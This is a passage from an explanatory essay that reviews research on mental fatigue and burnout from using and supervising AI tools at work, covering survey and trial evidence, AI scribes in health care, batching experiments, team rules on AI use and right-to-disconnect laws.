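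Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that developers who find agents harder to supervise also feel worse about their work. Those who had more trouble monitoring agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also more likely to doubt their own way of working when they saw how productive others were with agents (0.37). Yet about a quarter of respondents said that agents both made coding more enjoyable and reduced their satisfaction with the work. These mixed feelings resemble the ones that surprised Ye.

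The researchers wrote the survey questions themselves and did not include a burnout questionnaire. They surveyed only current users of agents, so they missed anyone who had given agents up as too tiring. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible.

### What "brain fry" measures

The best-known study of cognitive strain from AI covers many more occupations. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Those who had experienced it described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

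According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said yes when asked if they had *ever* experienced "brain fry." This includes people who felt it once and people who felt it every day, so the figure can't show how many are exhausted at any given time. The question also described the fatigue as a result of AI use, so respondents had to decide for themselves what had made them tired.

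Rates of AI "brain fry" varied widely between jobs. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives 26% for marketing, 19% for human resources, 18% for software development and about 9% for managers and leaders. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* gives the lowest rate as 5%, for legal and compliance staff. Fewer than 1,500 people were spread across these and other jobs, so some groups were small. If 100 marketers had answered, the 26% rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

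Bedard and colleagues distinguish brain fry from burnout. In a passage that ITPro quotes, they explain that burnout measures usually focus on physical and emotional distress, while brain fry comes from pushing attention and working memory past their limits. Their results support the distinction, since people who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue.

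| People who reported this | Difference from people who didn't |
|---|---|
| AI that needed a lot of direct oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| AI that replaced routine or repetitive tasks | Burnout scores 15% lower, mental fatigue no lower |
| An employer that expected more work because of AI | Mental fatigue 12% higher |
| An employer that valued work-life balance | Mental fatigue 28% lower |
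| Brain fry | 39% higher scores for major errors, 11% higher for minor ones |

Raised expectations were associated with more fatigue, as Ranganathan and Ye's account predicts. But the largest difference in fatigue was between employers that seemed to value work-life balance and those that didn't, and work-life balance affected fatigue long before AI. Unless the researchers separated the effect of overseeing AI from the effect of the employer, some of the fatigue associated with AI oversight could come from working for a demanding company that also uses a lot of AI.

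Among workers with brain fry, 34% were actively planning to quit, compared with 25% of other workers. The gap matters to employers, but not everyone who plans to quit does so, and people who already dislike their jobs may be more likely to report strain of any kind.

Respondents felt more productive with a second AI tool and slightly more so with a third. With four or more, their self-rated productivity "plummeted," according to Rogelberg, or "dipped," according to Search Engine Journal. People who use four or more tools may have more complicated jobs, so the drop doesn't establish that removing one would make them more productive.

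### Whether AI is the cause

In these surveys, each worker reported both their AI use and their strain, at one point in time. A worker who is tired for any reason may give higher ratings for effort, overload and mistakes, which would make the three appear connected.

Heavy users may also differ from other workers to begin with. Bedard told Axios that the team began the research partly because they saw brain fry in people considered high performers. Such people might have been tired even without AI. In the summary on its website, BCG rightly says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

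The cause could even run the other way, with exhausted people turning to AI to save effort. To examine this, Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 employees in China twice, a month apart. Their method can be summarized as:

later burnout = *a* × earlier burnout + *b* × earlier AI use + other factors

Because the model includes earlier burnout, *b* measures whether heavier users had more burnout than their earlier answers would predict. The estimate was 0.11, meaning that someone whose AI use was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher had burnout 0.11 standard deviations higher a month later. AI use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in later burnout.

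Most of this small link came from people feeling less effective at their jobs, and some from greater cynicism. The link with emotional exhaustion, the part of burnout closest to what Ranganathan and Ye warn about, was too weak to distinguish from chance. People with more burnout also used AI more a month later, but this result weakened when Wang and Li analyzed the data slightly differently. They had recruited whoever was available, and a month is a short time for studying a condition that develops slowly.

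Savolainen and colleagues surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in the fall of 2024 and followed up in the spring and fall of 2025. They found no detectable link between daily AI use and exhaustion, whether they compared different people or the same person at different times. Average exhaustion fell only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 30, while the share of AI users who used it daily rose from 42% to 54%. People who dropped out had been somewhat more exhausted at the start, which may have lowered the later averages.

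This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that AI generally exhausts its users. It is weaker evidence about people who supervise several agents, because the survey didn't separate them from other daily users.

Savolainen and colleagues found that workers who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted. In an additional analysis of workers who did so more than average, greater AI use was associated with slightly greater exhaustion. That would fit Ranganathan and Ye's claim that colleagues' visible output creates pressure, but Savolainen and colleagues did not find this association in their main analysis and advise caution about the additional one.

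### When AI removes a task

The only randomized evidence on AI and burnout comes from health care, and it mostly suggests that AI reduces burnout. In *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, Fang, Han and Ma (2026) reviewed 43 studies. Twenty measured burnout or one of its main components, and three were randomized. All three randomized studies tested AI meant to help clinicians, and burnout or exhaustion fell in each. In studies without random assignment, AI that monitored or controlled workers tended to be associated with more burnout or other strain.

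Two of the randomized studies tested AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. Gong and colleagues combined three studies of such tools and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half. If half of a clinic's doctors had burnout before, about 32% would have it afterward. But the studies were small, and their participants had volunteered to try the tools early. For a new setting that also started at 50%, the researchers' range runs from about 6% to about 79%, so burnout could fall or rise. They rate the certainty of the finding as low.

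AI that reads medical images or recommends treatment had mixed effects on workload and sometimes increased it. These tools give clinicians another opinion to check, while a scribe takes over typing they already had to do. *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, a study of Chinese physicians, found no direct link between using generative AI and burnout. In interviews, physicians said checking the AI's output used up much of the time it saved, and they rarely rested in the time left over. "The system gets faster, but the environment just gets more competitive," one said.

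The number of patients limits how much note-taking a clinic has to do, whereas work on a software product has no such natural limit, but that number can rise. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, and clinicians were more likely to say they could fit in extra urgent patients. If clinics start booking those patients routinely, some of the relief could disappear. Few studies of scribes have followed clinicians for more than three months.

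## Whether rules on AI use can keep workloads in check

A clinic can keep the relief an AI scribe brings by deciding not to fill the saved time with extra patients. Ranganathan and Ye want companies to make such decisions deliberately, through an "AI practice" of shared rules on when and how people use AI at work, when they should stop, and how far their jobs should grow as AI makes more possible. Ye told Counts that the aim was to keep productivity gains sustainable, not to slow innovation. No published account describes a test of the proposal at the company in the Haas study, so the evidence has to come from similar rules elsewhere.

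The researchers doubt that employees can set these limits alone, because the extra work feels voluntary and the strain takes time to show. A team-wide rule also makes it less risky to cut back, because everyone slows down together.

### The three parts of an AI practice

Ye suggests taking a brief, structured pause before major decisions to hear a counterargument or explain how the choice serves one of the organization's goals. Suppose a product manager has built a prototype with AI and wants to add it to the product. Before any engineer starts work on it, a colleague spends five minutes making the best case against it, and the product manager names the goal it serves. This would slow work a little and prevent some task expansion.

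However, many jobs at the company widened through small experiments that nobody would have called a major decision. A team could address this by requiring people to pause whenever someone else will have to review or maintain what they have made.

Sequencing means deciding when work moves forward. Teams deliver non-urgent notifications in batches, hold updates until natural breaks and protect time for focus. For example, a developer could start three AI agents at nine and work on a design until 11:30 before checking what the agents have produced. Sequencing mainly targets parallel work and the constant switching it causes. It could also help with blurred boundaries, since people have less reason to send a prompt at nine in the evening if they won't see the result until morning.

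But the team shouldn't hold every notification, because an agent that stops for input at 9:10 would sit idle for more than two hours. The team has to agree in advance which alerts can interrupt people.

Ye calls the remaining part "human grounding," which means protecting time for check-ins, shared reflection and conversation. A team might meet for 20 minutes every Tuesday so that each person can mention anything new they have started. It might also eat lunch together on Thursdays without laptops. The meeting is meant to limit task expansion by letting colleagues question a new project before it grows, and the lunch protects a break.

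### Experiments on batching messages

The best evidence on sequencing comes from a study of phone notifications. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to get their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. After two weeks, people who got three batches a day reported less stress than those who got notifications as usual (2.4 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale) and felt more productive (4.9 against 4.4). They also unlocked their phones about a third less often.

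Getting notifications in hourly batches made little difference. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those who got them as usual, and even those who got three batches worried more about missing something important. The timing a rule sets therefore seems to matter, and a team that checks its agents every hour may gain very little.

Fitz and colleagues could not change how quickly participants' coworkers expected an answer. In *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022) studied email batching at a Dutch financial services company. For a month, the company encouraged four teams to check email no more than three times a day, while three other teams carried on as usual. It chose the teams by location, not at random, and only 53 of the 112 workers completed surveys both before and just after the trial.

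Emotional exhaustion fell by about 0.3 points more in the batching teams, on a seven-point scale, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Two weeks later it had shrunk to about 0.1. The benefit right after the trial was greater for people who received at least 25 emails a day. It also depended on how quickly people thought the company expected them to reply:

effect of batching on exhaustion = −1.61 + 0.28 × expectation of quick replies

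The expectation is rated from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The equation predicts that exhaustion falls by about one point for someone who answered 2 and doesn't fall for someone who answered 6. These figures are rough because the group was small, but they suggest that batching does little good where people still feel they have to answer at once. When asked why they hadn't fully kept to the limit, 72% of participants mentioned clients and 31% mentioned their own temptation to check.

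Holding back an agent's results should be easier than ignoring a client, who may resent the wait. But people would still be tempted to check, and they would still have to meet any deadline that depends on acting on results immediately.

### Planned time off for consultants

Perlow and Porter (2009), in *Making Time Off Predictable*, tested a rule that applied to whole teams of consultants at BCG, long before the firm's surveys about AI. Everyone on one four-person team had to take a full day off in the middle of each week. Because this cut their working time to 80%, BCG added a fifth consultant so that the client still had the equivalent of four full-time people.

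Another team kept the same staff, but each member had one night a week without work or messages after 6 p.m. Consultants resisted at first. One asked whether the night off would force them to work more at weekends, and others feared that colleagues who seemed to work harder would get the promotions. But they took 98% of the nights off in the week they were planned for. The team's average working week fell from 64.5 hours to 57.7, according to a review of Perlow's later book by Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal.

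Ten more teams then tried a night off. Over five months, members' agreement with the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

Each team also met every week to check whether people had taken their free night and, if they hadn't, to find out why. At one meeting, consultants pointed out that their project leader tended to hand out assignments late in the afternoon, and the leader began spreading them through the day. Teams that kept up only the night off or only the meeting had much poorer results. This supports Ye's emphasis on protected time for talk, provided that people use some of it to discuss how much work they have.

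The study has clear weaknesses as evidence for an AI practice. Perlow and Porter did not assign teams at random, and the published accounts don't report how hours changed for a comparison team. Senior partners backed the experiments and facilitators followed the teams closely, which is more attention than most companies would give a rule about notifications. The consultants' extra work also came largely from clients and colleagues, whereas employees in the Haas study often created their own.

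### An experiment that made AI users stop and think

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested something closer to Ye's pauses. The Microsoft researchers asked 297 US workers to write two professional briefs with AI, including one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group saw panels prompting them to specify their reader, goal and scope, and then to choose how to break up the task, before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window.

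| Average for the first brief | With the panels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Mental load (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The briefs written with the panels were better. An AI judge scored them only 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, but people who rated a sample of the briefs saw a difference of 0.44. Still, participants who used the panels rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it.

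Nobody had the panels for the second brief, but the group that had used them earlier still wrote slightly better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. Both groups took about 11 minutes, with no clear difference in reported mental load. A short period of enforced pauses might teach a habit that adds little time or mental load afterward, although a single session can't show whether the habit lasts for months.

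The result is less encouraging as a remedy for overwork, because the pause made the task longer and more tiring while it was in force. A pause reduces someone's total workload only if it prevents later repairs or leads them to drop the task. Kewenig and colleagues could not observe either, since participants wrote both briefs and then stopped. They also tested a pause to plan before drafting, whereas Ye proposes a pause to hear a counterargument before deciding.

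The researchers warn that people given the choice are likely to turn down a tool that feels less helpful. Although the best briefs earned a bonus, 40% of participants copied much of the task description into their prompts for the second brief. This gives some support to Ranganathan and Ye's doubts about leaving people to regulate themselves.

### Rules that leave the workload alone

Critics who blame employers and competition for the extra work can object that an AI practice changes how people work but leaves their targets, staffing and pay as they were. Suppose an engineer has 36 hours of their own work each week and 8 hours of checking colleagues' AI-assisted code. Batching notifications saves 2 hours of switching:

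36 + 8 − 2 = 42 hours

In a 40-hour week, the engineer still has to find 2 hours in the evening. Pauses and team lunches might make the week more pleasant, but they also take time. Ranganathan and Ye say that an AI practice should cover how far work expands, but none of the routines Ye described limits the amount of work.

One alternative is to count review as work. A manager might give the engineer 36 hours of tasks and plan no time for review. If the plan included the 8 hours of review, the manager would see that the engineer has only 32 hours left for other tasks, and would have to postpone something or ask product managers to submit less code.

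A team can also agree on what a person will drop before they take on anything new. If a product manager wants to maintain a tool for sorting customer complaints, they might hand over a monthly report or stop producing it. This rule deals directly with workload creep, but it would also stop some useful experiments, so it makes more sense for lasting responsibilities than for an afternoon's prototype.

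When the work is valuable and employees can't drop any of it, the company can hire more people. BCG added staff to the team that took a full day off, so that experiment tested extra staff as much as time off. Hiring costs far more than a rule about notifications, and it removes the saving that some companies hope to get from AI.

### What a right to disconnect can do

Some countries have tried to protect time off with a legal right to disconnect, which lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours. *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?* (Regier, 2026) studied the effects of this right in France, Belgium, Spain, Ireland and Portugal, using European survey data on private-sector employees whose jobs suited remote work. The measures took effect at different times between 2017 and 2022, so Regier could compare changes in life satisfaction, happiness and health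 before and after each one.

Wellbeing improved modestly in countries where strong unions or other institutions helped workers use the right to disconnect. Men benefited more consistently than women, who may spend some of the time they gain on housework and childcare. The measures also differ widely. Portugal tells employers not to contact staff outside working hours, while Ireland has only a code of practice. Regier warns that where workers have little power, such a right may just leave them with the same work to do in fewer hours. The survey did not consistently record who worked remotely, so the comparison may include people who already had little contact from work outside their hours.

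Right-to-disconnect laws may also benefit employers. *Are Right to Disconnect Laws Good for Companies?* (2025), a research summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, links these laws to higher profits and Ontario's law to greater employee satisfaction. Profits rose about as much in shops and hospitality as in other industries, so the researchers doubt that the gain came from workers spending more in their free time.

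Research from Norway gives reason for caution. *The right to disconnect* (2025), a study by the research institute Fafo that included surveys of 4,031 employees and 1,200 managers, found that few workplaces had formal guidelines on availability and that employers often communicated their expectations poorly. Yet the union and industry representatives interviewed for it considered a national law impractical, partly because many employees value flexibility, and preferred local rules.

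A right to disconnect would also not cover much of the evening work in the Haas study. It protects people from messages sent by a manager, colleague or client, but someone who opens a chatbot at 9 p.m. to try out an idea isn't responding to anyone. The law could still help indirectly by making it less normal to share the result that night.

Similarly, *A right to disconnect as a necessary addition to working time reduction* (2026) argues that shorter official hours may achieve little unless workloads also shrink and employees have strong protection against work spreading into their time off.

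### The case for starting with rules

Supporters of an AI practice could reply that a team can start one tomorrow. Delaying notifications until 11:30 requires no budget, whereas hiring an engineer takes months and a new law may take years. The BCG team with one night off cut its hours without adding staff, so rules about time can sometimes reduce work as well as rearrange it.

Teams may also write better rules than head office. *For AI Productivity Gains, Let Team Leaders Write the Rules*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a survey in which only 47% of respondents said corporate AI policies reflected the realities of their work. A team leader knows which alerts are urgent and which engineer is doing most of the reviewing, but usually can't lower the company's targets or approve a new position.

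The rules also take up working time. A half-hour weekly meeting of eight people uses four hours. The meeting is worth having if it uncovers work the team can drop or gives the leader evidence to take to senior management. For instance, when people repeatedly fail to take a protected evening off, the leader has a good reason to ask for a later deadline or another engineer. Rules on AI use are a sensible first step if they help in these ways, but they are a poor substitute for changing the workload.

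### What a manager could track over three months

A manager can't tell from output alone whether a team has become more productive or is working at a pace it can't keep up, because output rises in both cases. The manager could record how the team works for a month, then introduce the rules and keep measuring for two more months. The Dutch email trial shows why a few weeks aren't enough, since its apparent benefit had mostly disappeared two weeks after it ended.

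| What to track | How to track it | Sign of higher productivity | Sign of unsustainable effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Count changes that are still in use after 30 days and needed no major repair | More changes last | People start more, but no more of it lasts |
| Working time | Ask each week for total hours, including evenings and working lunches | Hours stay level or fall | Hours rise with output |
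| Review | Record hours spent on colleagues' work and how long colleagues wait | Both stay level | Either keeps rising |
| Unfinished tasks | Count them every Friday | The number stays level | The number grows |
| New responsibilities | Note what each person dropped to make room | Most replace something | Most are simply added |
| Exhaustion | Ask the same questions every month | Scores stay level or fall | Scores rise |

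To measure exhaustion, the manager could use the four questions from the Dutch trial, including how often people feel "used up at the end of the workday." The manager could also ask whether each person can sustain the current way of working for the whole project, which Perlow and Porter had teams discuss every week. Neither replaces a proper assessment of burnout, and three months is too short to rule it out.

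Comparing output with hours gives a first answer. If a team finishes 25% more lasting work while its hours rise by 10%, output per hour has grown by:

1.25 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.14, or about 14%

The rest of the increase came from longer hours. Even the 14% may partly reflect harder work in each hour, so the manager should look at it alongside the exhaustion scores. Changes made in the third month need another 30 days before anyone can judge whether they last.

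A busy season could affect all these measures. If two teams do similar work, one can adopt the rules a month or two after the other and serve as a comparison until then. With only a few people in each team, small differences between them will still be weak evidence of the rules' effect.

People also need to be able to answer honestly. If the answers affect performance reviews, an exhausted employee has good reason to report feeling fine, and the tracking may add to the pressure. Someone outside the team could collect the answers anonymously and give the manager only averages. If lasting output rises but so do exhaustion and unfinished tasks, the manager should cut the number of tasks before adding another rule about notifications.
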